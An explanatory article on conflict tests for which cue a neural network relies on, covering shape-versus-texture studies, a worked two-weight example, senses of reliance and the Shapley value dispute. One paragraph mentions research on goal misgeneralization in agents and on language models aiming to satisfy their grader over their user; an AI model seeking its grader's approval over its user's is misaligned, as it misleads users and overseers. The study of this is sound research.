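# Do conflict inputs outside the training distribution reveal which cue a neural network relied on?

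## How conflict tests work and why they are disputed

A conflict test is a method for finding out which property of an input a trained neural network uses to reach its answer. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network learns, and several rules often fit the examples. Most photographs of ducks, for instance, also show water. A network that labels them correctly may be responding to the duck or to the water, and more photographs of ducks on water would not show which.

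A cue is a property of the input that predicts the correct answer. Two cues are tied when they always agree in the training data, so that either alone would give the right answer. To test which one a network relies on, a researcher builds a conflict input, in which the cues predict different answers, and records which cue's answer the network gives. Because conflict inputs never occurred in training, researchers disagree about whether the response shows which cue the network had been relying on or only how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

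### Tied cues on a grid

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, lay out the possible images on a grid. A small version has three shapes and three colours, each of which stands for one of three classes:

| | Red (class 1) | Green (class 2) | Blue (class 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Square (class 1)** | in training, answer 1 | shape gives 1, colour gives 2 | shape gives 1, colour gives 3 |
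| **Triangle (class 2)** | shape gives 2, colour gives 1 | in training, answer 2 | shape gives 2, colour gives 3 |
| **Ellipse (class 3)** | shape gives 3, colour gives 1 | shape gives 3, colour gives 2 | in training, answer 3 |

Training uses only the diagonal cells. The network sees many red squares, green triangles and blue ellipses, in different places and at different angles, but never a blue triangle. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs from which the training data are drawn. The other six cells have a frequency of zero in this distribution, so inputs from them are off-distribution.

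A network that follows colour gets every training image right, and so does a network that follows shape. Scimeca and colleagues prove that every parameter setting that follows colour across the whole grid also solves the diagonal, that every setting that follows shape does too, and that no setting follows both across the whole grid. Accuracy on the diagonal therefore cannot show which cue a network follows. A blue triangle separates the two, because a network that follows colour answers 3 and one that follows shape answers 2. With size as a third tied cue, a small blue triangle separates all three, since each cue gives a different answer.

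Scimeca and colleagues turn such responses into a score for each cue by computing how often the network gives that cue's answer over the whole grid, with every cell counting equally. A network that always follows colour scores 100% for colour. It scores a third for shape because the two cues still agree in three of the nine cells. When they trained several kinds of network on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation were all tied, the score for colour was near 100%.

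A network could use both cues, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which one it relied on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this without conflict inputs in *What shapes feature representations?*. They trained networks on pairs of tied cues, then measured how well they could recover each cue from the networks' internal activity. One cue was always much easier to recover than the other, with colour easier than shape and shape easier than texture. The harder cue in a pair was sometimes harder to recover than in an untrained network. A network can contain information that does not affect its answers, so these results do not prove which cue the networks relied on, but they suggest that networks seldom treat tied cues equally.

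### The shape and texture test

In real photographs, things shaped like cats nearly always have cat fur. The best-known conflict test uses images in which shape and texture disagree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran this test on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters across an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A common belief at the time was that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some scattered findings suggested otherwise. For example, the networks could still recognise images after researchers had destroyed the overall shape.

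The team first removed texture by testing the networks on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects, and the networks did much worse than people. But the training data contained no drawings, and CNNs tend to perform poorly after any large change in image statistics, so the failure might have had little to do with shape. The team wanted test images that looked more like photographs, so they used style transfer, an algorithm that gives one image the surface appearance of another.

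They began with 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. For shape, they collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category. For texture, they collected 48 images, three per category. The elephant images showed patches of skin, while the bottle images showed many bottles packed together because a bottle has no distinctive surface. They used only source images that all four tested networks classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might ignore a texture in a conflict image because it could not recognise that texture in any image.

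These sources allow 7,680 pairings. The team made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture categories in a sixteen-by-sixteen version of the grid. The scoring leaves out the 80 images on the diagonal, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, because they contain no conflict.

Scoring works like this. For a cat with elephant skin, the answer "cat" counts as a shape response and "elephant" as a texture response, and any other answer drops out. The score, usually called shape bias, is

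n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where the two terms are the numbers of shape and texture responses. Ten people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and then clicked on one of 16 icons, under instructions that there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The networks scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture and people mainly by shape, even though both do well on ordinary photographs.

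A shape bias of 80% means that the network named the shape in 80% of the trials where it named either the shape or the texture, but it doesn't show how often the network named either one. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, point out that the procedure discards all trials where the network names neither category, which are a large proportion of the total. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a network which names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and so recognises hardly anything in them, gets the same score as one which names them in 80% and 20%.

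The 2018 figures are now out of date. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports shape biases of roughly 53% to 74% for models that answer questions about images in words, which is well below the human level. The test remains in use, and Kim and colleagues call it the de facto standard. Researchers still dispute what it showed about the original networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) base the conclusion in the title on a suppression test, which weakens one cue in ordinary images and measures the loss of accuracy. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the texture bias is real and comes from the networks' architecture.

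### When the cues are goals

Researchers use the same design to test agents, which are networks that learn from reward which actions to take. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play games. In one game, the agent was rewarded for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behavior. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

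A second experiment closely resembles the grid. The agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues caution that other goals might also explain such results. For the coin game, they ran further experiments to rule out the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level.

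In its definitions, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out the general problem that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it. Language models raise a version of this problem, because a model that does good work may be aiming to please its user or to satisfy whatever process grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a conflict test for this case. The test trains the model further on synthetic documents in which the grader and the user have opposing preferences, then checks which preference the model's behaviour follows. Teaching the model only that its grader likes a certain coding style would settle little, because the model may infer that the user likes it too.

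### The objection

Nobody disputes that ResNet-50 answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin, or that the test shows how the network responds to such pictures. The dispute is over whether this response also reveals which cue the network uses on ordinary photographs. *Visual Categorization*, a commentary in the journal eLife, draws that inference from the same example, arguing that unfamiliar examples can reveal the principle a learner has learned.

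The objection is that a network's response to conflicting cues may not show what produced its correct answers when the cues agreed. Training adjusts a network according to its errors on the training data, where the cues always agree, so it never rewarded or penalised any response to conflicting cues.

Suppose a network gives one fixed answer for each cell of the small grid. The six cells off the diagonal have three possible answers each, so there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill them in, all of which are perfect on the training data. Only one of these follows colour in every cell, and only one follows shape. Many of the other 727 follow colour for some combinations and shape for others. The pattern of answers also doesn't determine the mechanism that produced it. A network might check colour and shape together on familiar inputs and fall back on colour when the two disagree. It would look like a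 pure colour-follower in the conflict test, even though it used shape on every training image.

The choice among these possibilities depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training procedure favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Off-diagonal answers are not arbitrary, because they come from the same parameters that fit the diagonal. But they are extrapolations to inputs unlike any in training, and they may depend as much on the network's design or its random starting values as on the data.

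Versions of this argument also appear in work on explaining the outputs of trained models, where a common technique is to change or remove one part of the input and see what happens. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses shuffling one column of a data table to see how much a model depends on it. When columns are correlated, shuffling creates impossible records, such as a child listed as retired, and the model has to extrapolate on them.

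Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, come closest to stating the objection as it applies to conflict tests. They imagine a network that learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain one of its judgements, a researcher replaces the word with a blank placeholder and records the change in output. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the network had no data from which to learn a response to it, and its output depends largely on the designers' choices and on chance. Hase and colleagues accept that, for one particular trained network, replacing the word caused the change in output. But they question whether the change shows how the network learned to treat that feature as evidence, which is how people interpret it.

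The parallel is not exact, because a placeholder is entirely new, whereas a blue triangle combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape. A network might well apply what it learned about each, though how far it does so has to be tested. Still, better experimental technique cannot remove the difficulty. As long as two cues are perfectly correlated in training, every input that makes them disagree lies outside the training distribution, and the network's answers to inputs inside the distribution cannot alone show which cue it used.

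The objection that conflict images fall outside the training distribution is often confused with a weaker complaint, that the images are badly made. Critics have found real flaws in the style-transfer images, such as texture that spills over the background. Better images would fix those flaws but would not answer the objection, as an experiment of Kayyam's shows. In its training images, every square carries a grating and every circle carries dots, and the test swaps the textures. The drawings are tiny and plain, with texture only on the object and a neutral background. Networks that were almost perfect on the original pairing followed texture after the swap. The pictures are well made, but the training set contained no dotted squares. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues wanted style transfer to give their images a "natural statistic". It makes the images more like photographs overall, but ImageNet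 still doesn't contain cats with elephant skin.

Researchers and critics disagree about what a network's responses to conflict inputs show. Some think they reveal the cue the network relied on, while others think they reflect extrapolation. A third, intermediate group trusts only small conflicts, in which the cues disagree slightly and the input stays near the training data. Three kinds of evidence bear on the dispute: whether separately trained networks agree on conflict inputs, whether conflict results match tests on ordinary inputs, and what happens when training includes conflicts.

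## What it means for a network to rely on a cue

Some of the disagreement over conflict tests comes from different meanings of "rely". A researcher who writes that a network relied on texture may mean that its answer would change if the texture changed, that it would make more mistakes without the texture, or that it could not have learned the task from shape alone. Each claim needs its own test, and the tests can give conflicting results for the same network. We can work this out by hand for a network with two parameters.

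### A network with two weights

The input consists of two numbers, x1 for cue 1 and x2 for cue 2. The network multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

f(x1, x2) = w1·x1 + w2·x2

The two cues always agree in training, where half the inputs are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). The target, meaning the correct output, equals x1. The sign of the output counts as the network's answer, so on the conflict input (1, −1), a positive output matches cue 1 and a negative output matches cue 2.

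Because x2 equals x1 on every training input, the output on those inputs is (w1 + w2)·x1. It matches the target whenever w1 + w2 = 1, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all fit perfectly.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to how steeply the error falls as that weight changes. The squared error on either training input is (w1 + w2 − 1)². Its slope with respect to w1 is 2(w1 + w2 − 1), and its slope with respect to w2 is the same. Every step therefore adds the same amount to both weights. The sum moves towards 1, while the difference w1 − w2 stays where it started. Three different starts lead to three different networks:

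| | Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | (0.9, −0.3) | (1.1, −0.1) | 1.2, follows cue 1 |
| **Network B** | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, no preference |
| **Network C** | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8, follows cue 2 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. Their output on the conflict input (1, −1) is w1 − w2. Training doesn't change this difference, so each network gives the same output on that input before and after training, and a conflict test measures the difference between its starting weights.

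This is a case of a general result, which Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. In linear models like this one, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and if it reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one closest to its starting point. Here the training inputs all lie along the direction (1, 1) and the conflict input is at right angles to it, so training does not change the model's response to the conflict input. In a deep network, the same parameters help produce the output on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so training on tied cues does change how the network responds to conflicts. The linear case proves only that a perfect fit to the training data need not constrain those responses at all.

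### Four senses of reliance

Counterfactual reliance is how much the output would change if one cue changed and the other stayed fixed. For cue 1, starting from the ordinary input (1, 1), it is

f(1, 1) − f(−1, 1) = 2·w1

and for cue 2 it is 2·w2. Network C scores 0.2 for cue 1 and 1.8 for cue 2. Network A scores 2.2 and −0.2, where the minus sign means that cue 2 pushes slightly towards the wrong answer. The bare answer to a conflict input would not reveal this, nor would it reveal that network C makes some use of cue 1. Cue preference only compares the two cues.

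The input (−1, 1) in the formula is a conflict input, so computing counterfactual reliance requires knowing how the network responds to conflict. If "rely" means counterfactual reliance, conflict tests measure reliance directly. The starting input doesn't affect the result in a linear network, but it would in a network that switches rules when the cues disagree.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the same idea into an average over a whole dataset. They replace x1 in each example with x1*, the value from another example drawn at random, and see how much the error grows:

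E[L(y, f(x1*, x2))] − E[L(y, f(x1, x2))]

Here y is the target, L is the error and E means the average. (Their main definition is a ratio, but its denominator would be zero for a network with no error.) In the two-weight network, half the replacements leave x1 unchanged and half flip it, which produces a squared error of 4·w1², so the average increase is 2·w1². For cue 1, the increase is 2.42 in network A, 0.5 in network B and 0.02 in network C. A worst-case version in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) instead sets x1 to the single value that raises the error most. If the choice is between 1 and −1, it gives the same numbers here.

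Conditional reliance uses the same formula but requires x1* to come from an example with the same value of x2, so the cue takes only values that occur with that x2. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. Shuffling wealth among people of the same age shows how much a model depends on information in wealth that age doesn't provide, without creating impossible combinations of the two.

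When the cues are tied, examples with the same x2 also have the same x1, so under this restriction every replacement is identical to the original. Conditional reliance is therefore zero for both cues in all three networks, and it would be zero in any other network trained on tied cues. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) states the general principle that the error cannot change if the altered data have the same distribution as the original data. Conditional reliance is zero here because neither cue carries information that the other lacks, so it does not show that the networks ignore their inputs.

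"Conditional" has another meaning in the dispute over Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a conditional Shapley value can credit a feature the model never uses.

Removal reliance is the accuracy that the network loses when a researcher blanks out a cue. For cue 1 it is

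accuracy of f(x1, x2) − accuracy of f(0, x2)

with zero as the blank value because it lies halfway between 1 and −1. With cue 1 blanked, network A outputs −0.1·x2, which has the wrong sign every time, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. No other removal costs anything. Network C follows cue 2 when the cues conflict, yet with cue 2 blanked it outputs 0.1·x1, which is weak but has the right sign.

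A conflict test would therefore indicate that network C relies on cue 2, and a removal test would indicate that it relies on neither cue. Both results are accurate, because the conflict test shows which cue prevails when the two conflict, while the removal test shows whether the remaining cue is enough.

The size of the disagreement depends on how the researcher measures the damage. Accuracy reflects only the sign of the output. Blanking cue 2 raises network C's squared error by 0.81, and blanking cue 1 raises it by 0.01, so a removal test based on squared error would rank the cues as the conflict test does. The result also varies with how much the researcher weakens the cue. Network A depends on cue 1 for every correct answer, but it stays perfectly accurate until cue 1 falls below one-eleventh of its normal strength, so halving cue 1 would cause no loss of accuracy. Removal also creates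 unfamiliar inputs, because zero never occurred in training, just as the placeholder described by Hase and colleagues never did.

Historical reliance asks whether training needed the cue. A researcher deletes cue 1 from the data, trains a new network f₋₁ by the same procedure, and compares its error with the original's:

E[L(y, f₋₁(x2))] − E[L(y, f(x1, x2))]

With only x2 available, gradient descent brings w2 to 1 and the error to zero. The same happens with only x1, so historical reliance is zero for both cues. Fisher and colleagues call this quantity algorithm reliance and point out that it compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the cue.

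The table gives the results for all four senses, with cue 1 before the slash and cue 2 after it.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual** (change in output) | 2.2 / −0.2 | 1 / 1 | 0.2 / 1.8 |
| **Conditional** (rise in error) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Removal** (accuracy lost) | 100 points / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Historical** (rise in error) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

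Conditional and historical reliance are both zero for tied cues for the same reason. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that in linear models fitted by least squares, both kinds of measure depend on the part of a feature that cannot be predicted from the other features, which tied cues lack.

The senses also differ when cues are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, where the first five had equal influence on the target and the first two were highly correlated with each other. They trained neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Under free shuffling, both kinds of model appeared to depend more on the two correlated features than on the other three influential ones. The conditional and retraining measures instead gave the correlated pair lower importance,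 since each feature could partly substitute for the other.

Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features together and then retraining. In the two-weight example, a network given neither cue can do no better than always output zero, for a squared error of 1. The network therefore needs at least one of the cues, and either is enough. Geneticists have a similar problem when a backup gene takes over from one they have switched off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the usual remedy: hold the backup gene inactive, then vary the other. The same procedure works on network C. With cue 2 blanked, flipping cue 1 flips the answer, so cue 1 can determine the answer by itself.

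### What "during training" adds

Counterfactual and removal reliance are properties of the finished network. A researcher could measure them without knowing anything about how the network came to have its weights. Conditional reliance also concerns the finished network, but it depends on the data distribution as well. Historical reliance belongs to the training procedure and the data, which is why networks A, B and C cannot differ in it. (Fisher and colleagues also define the range of reliance across all models that predict about equally well, which describes no single network either.)

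*Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (Liu, 2026) shows that a trained network can rely on something it did not need to learn. Graph neural networks process items joined by links, and the type Liu studied learns matrices that transform the information passing along each link. Liu replaced these matrices in a network trained on the Minesweeper benchmark with ones that leave the information unchanged, and its score fell by 0.371 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But new networks trained to share one set of matrices across all links scored higher than the original. The original network relied heavily on its matrices, even though it did not need separate ones for each link to do well on the task.

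For example, suppose a network computes w·t·x and training ends with t = 5 and w = 0.2. Resetting t to 1 cuts the output to a fifth, which looks like strong reliance on t. Retraining w then raises it from 0.2 to 1, which fully restores the output.

Liu found this sort of reliance in the trained networks on all five benchmarks. On four, retrained alternatives recovered the full performance, but on the fifth, Roman-Empire, every alternative fell short. Liu also built an artificial task in which learned matrices had to align rotated signals. When the signals needed no alignment, resetting the matrices cut accuracy from over 99% to 77.3%, while a network retrained without them reached 99.9%. When the unaligned signals cancelled each other out, resetting and retraining both left accuracy at about chance. Removal and retraining can therefore agree only when the rest of the network has no other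 way to get the information.

The phrase "relied on during training" is ambiguous. It can refer to what the finished network uses on inputs like those in its training data, or to how the network changed as it learned. For the two-weight networks, comparing the weights before and after training answers the second question. Training raised both weights equally in each network, by 0.2 in network A, 0.5 in network B and 0.3 in network C. Network C already preferred cue 2 before training, and training reduced that preference in relative terms, since cue 1 pushed the wrong way at first and helps a little now.

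None of the four measures captures this history. Even the one called historical shows only whether training could have succeeded without a cue, not what training did when the cue was present. A record of how the weights changed is also limited because, as Liu notes, a change in some parameters during training does not prove that the network's predictions depend on them.

### A consistent preference that the data did not require

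In the example so far, the preference came from arbitrary starting weights, so a researcher who trained many networks from different starts would see conflicting results and might grow suspicious. The preference becomes consistent if cue 2 varies on a larger scale, so that x2 = 3·x1. The training inputs are then (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the target is still x1.

The output on training inputs is (w1 + 3·w2)·x1, so any weights with w1 + 3·w2 = 1 fit perfectly. But x2 is three times as large as x1, so the gradient of the error is three times as large for w2 as for w1, and gradient descent changes w2 three times as fast. If both weights start at zero, they keep the ratio 1 to 3 and converge to (0.1, 0.3), where 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. On the input (1, 3), cue 1 supplies 0.1 of the output and cue 2 supplies 0.9. On the conflict input (1, −3), the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the network follows cue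 2.

Every run from zero weights ends at this solution, and runs from small random weights end close to it. In the counterfactual sense, the network relies mostly on cue 2, since flipping cue 2 changes the output by 1.8 and flipping cue 1 changes it by only 0.2. But weights of (1, 0), which follow cue 1, also fit the training data perfectly, so the two solutions have the same training error.

The choice came from inductive bias, here the combination of gradient descent and a start at zero. The scale of cue 2 is a fact about the data, but it matters only because gradient descent responds to scale, not because it makes cue 2 a better predictor. If someone recorded cue 2 in units that made it range from −1 to 1, the same procedure would give (0.5, 0.5), with no preference for either cue.

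Changing the training method also changes the result. Coordinate descent, which adjusts only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, would leave w1 at zero and end at (0, 1/3), with cue 2 supplying the whole output. Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent on such problems ends at the same point regardless of step size. But in an example with a single training input, (1, 2), natural gradient descent reached different solutions with different step sizes, all of which fit the input perfectly.

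If a network responds to conflict inputs in the same way across repeated training runs, the response is not due to pure chance. But those runs usually share the same data and training procedure, so their agreement doesn't show whether the data required the preference for one cue or the training procedure produced it.

### When "change one cue, hold the other" is well defined

Counterfactual reliance assumes that a researcher can change one cue and leave the other alone. This is easy in the two-weight network and in tables of data, because each cue is a separate input. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an approach that treats the numbers entering a model as distinct from the real-world features they record. A researcher can change the age in a record without altering the other entries, even if no real person could match the result.

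Images are harder because an image network has no separate texture input to change. Its inputs are pixels, and shape and texture are both patterns in the same pixels.

Philosophers of causation have worked out what a clean change requires. On the account of the philosopher James Woodward, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an intervention on X is a way of testing whether X affects Y, and it must meet four conditions:

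- The intervention alone determines the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any through which X acts on Y.

A drug trial without a placebo fails the second condition, because being given a pill may help patients even if the drug does nothing.

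A researcher who builds an image can easily meet the conditions about where the change comes from. It is harder to change the texture without affecting anything else the network responds to. If the editing blurs the outline or adds visible artefacts, the answer may change for those reasons. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, used packed bottles as a texture. Applying that texture to a cat may fill it with small bottle shapes, and if the network then answers "bottle", it is unclear whether it responded to texture or shape.

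A second difficulty is that "the same cat with elephant skin" describes many possible images. The skin could be coarse or fine, and lit from any side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what would happen if X took a certain value is most naturally read as covering every intervention that gives X that value. If the network answers "elephant" for some of these images and "cat" for others, there is no single answer to what it would do with elephant skin. A researcher can only report the proportion of each answer, which depends on how the researcher made the images. A shape bias score is a proportion of this kind, averaged over particular textures and a particular editing method.

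Some cues cannot be varied independently. In a picture of dots, the total area of the dots equals their number times their average area, so a researcher cannot change the total while holding both of the others fixed. It makes no sense to ask how a network would respond to such a change, and the researcher has to choose which of the other two will change along with the total. Shape and texture overlap only partly. Fur makes a cat's outline ragged, so at a fine scale the outline belongs to both cues. A researcher who edits the image to give the cat elephant skin must either smooth the outline, which alters the shape, or keep the tufts, which leaves some of the fur.

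Philosophers have argued over similar cases, in which one property depends on another. A cat's shape in a photograph depends on the pixels, so nobody can change the shape while holding every pixel fixed. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that some well-known arguments about such cases make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. On that view, being unable to change shape without changing pixels is no reason to deny that shape affects a network's answer. The view is less helpful for shape and texture, since neither determines the other and they share only some of their pixels.

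The closer parallel is a dispute about parts and wholes. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on a philosophy blog, discusses Baumgartner and Casini's argument that nobody can manipulate a part and its whole independently, as an ideal intervention would require. The post replies that scientists intervene on parts and wholes all the time, so something must be wrong with the argument. Researchers similarly run experiments on shape and texture and get repeatable results, but they need to state what changed and what stayed fixed.

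Physical impossibility is less of a problem. There may be no physical process that could change the moon's gravitational pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward argues that it still makes sense to say the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the pull changed. A researcher doesn't need a theory to find out what a neural network would do. No one could photograph a living cat with elephant skin, but a researcher can make the image, run the network on it and record the output.

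Changing one cue without changing the other is easiest in simple designs. Langosco and colleagues could give a gem in their maze any colour without altering its outline, and in Kayyam's drawings the texture stays inside the object, so swapping it leaves the edge intact. For photographs, a researcher can define each cue by a measurement and check that editing one cue leaves the other's measurement unchanged. But isolating a cue does not remove the problem of inductive bias. Flipping x2 in the two-weight network changes only that input, and the response still depended entirely on the starting weights.

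## The view that conflict responses reveal reliance

Researchers who defend conflict tests argue that a preference can come from inductive bias and still be real. A trained network is a fixed function that gives an answer for any image of the right size, whether or not training included anything like it. If swapping the texture changes the answer, the network responds to texture, even if that response comes from its starting weights, as in the two-weight example.

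Defenders such as Scimeca and colleagues add that only off-diagonal tests, in which the cues conflict, will reveal a network's bias toward one cue. These tests also matter in practice, because cues that agreed in training can conflict later. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, give the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. A network that relies on texture may misclassify this animal, and a conflict test would have revealed that risk beforehand.

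### The same order of preference in different networks

Three different kinds of network favoured the same cue on conflict inputs, which we would not expect if their responses were arbitrary. Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20), and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them. On the simple drawings with four tied cues, all three followed colour, and the feed-forward network and the transformer followed almost nothing else. ResNet-20 followed colour less strongly and made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the team left colour out of the tied cues, size took its place and the order of the rest stayed the same.

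The team repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the tied cues. No cue dominated as colour had, but ethnicity ranked first, gender second and age last in all three kinds of network. The ranking held across ten runs from different starting weights.

Scimeca and colleagues also looked for the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each cue when that cue alone determined the label. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even a network with 273,000 could not fully learn orientation. The fewer parameters a cue needed, the more ResNet-20 preferred it. They argue that simple rules take up far more of the space of possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

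In the face experiment, the networks were perfect on the diagonal, but none of the three named cues accounted for that performance. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had found another, unlabelled cue. The networks could also have taken a majority vote among ethnicity, gender and age, which would be perfect on the diagonal too. With two classes per cue there are eight combinations, and each cue matches the majority in six of them, so every cue would score 75%. Under either explanation, a conflict test can rank the listed cues without describing the rule that the network follows.

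### The parallel dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who explain the outputs of trained models have had much the same argument, and they have worked it out in more detail. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. The players join a game one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the payout rises on joining. Averaging over every possible order gives

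φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

where M is the number of players, R is an order of joining, S_R is the group that joined before player i, and v is the payout that a group can earn. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the inputs as players. The payout for a group of inputs is the model's average output when only those inputs have known values.

The dispute is over how to fill in the unknown inputs. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the known inputs, so it uses only realistic combinations. The interventional version draws the unknown inputs regardless of the known ones, which breaks the correlation between inputs and can create combinations that never occur.

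Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a function that ignores its second input, f(x1, x2) = x1. The inputs are tied: half the time both are 0, and half the time both are 1. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **x1 only** | 1 | 1 |
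| **x2 only** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Both** | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, learning x2 first raises the average from 0.5 to 1, because x2 = 1 guarantees that x1 = 1. Learning it second adds nothing, so its credit is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. By the same reasoning, x1 gets 0.25, which means x2 receives half the credit even though the function ignores it. In the interventional column, x2 never changes the average, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

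The versions differ only in the row where x2 alone is known. In that row, the interventional figure is the average of f(1, 1) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 0. The interventional version gives the right answer about the function because it evaluates the function on the conflict input (0, 1), which never appears in the data.

The conditional version's error shrinks as the correlation weakens. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, analyzes a linear model whose two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the model gives x1 a weight of β and ignores x2, the conditional credit for x2 is (ρ/2)·β·x2.

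Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by treating the inputs of a program as causes of its output. We can learn something about x2 by observing x1, since both may come from a common source, but not by setting x1 ourselves. They therefore argue that the way to measure x1's effect on the output is to set x1 and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. They need no theory of how the features affect each other in the outside world, because their argument concerns only the program.

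Their numerical evidence is weaker. They built linear models, defined each input's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its average, and found that interventional values came closer to these contributions. But a derivation by Chen and colleagues shows that for a linear model this product is the interventional Shapley value, so they assumed what the comparison was meant to support.

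Chen and colleagues think interventional and conditional Shapley values are both legitimate, and that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their example of the first is a bank that refuses loans. Using records from a lending site, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave weight to features that the model did not use.

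Their example of the second is a search for genes that affect how a leukaemia responds to drugs. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist has no special interest in that model, so it helps to also credit genes that the model left out.

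By this division, which cue a network relies on is a question about the model, and that favours the interventional version and, with it, conflict inputs. Rozenfeld also prefers the interventional version. He accepts that it makes models extrapolate but considers this a practical difficulty, whereas he thinks the conditional version treats correlation as causation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses knowledge of how the features affect each other to separate a feature's direct effect from its indirect effects.

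Researchers now treat the dispute as a matter of stating which question they are asking. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent, and no attribution method is free of assumptions. *Null importance* (2026) finds that whether a feature counts as irrelevant depends entirely on the choice of payout. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that feature rankings are unstable under both versions when correlated features have nearly equal effects.

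### Laws of cue preference

Defenders can also point out that conflict responses are predictable. Hermann and colleagues explain them by a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right answer, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

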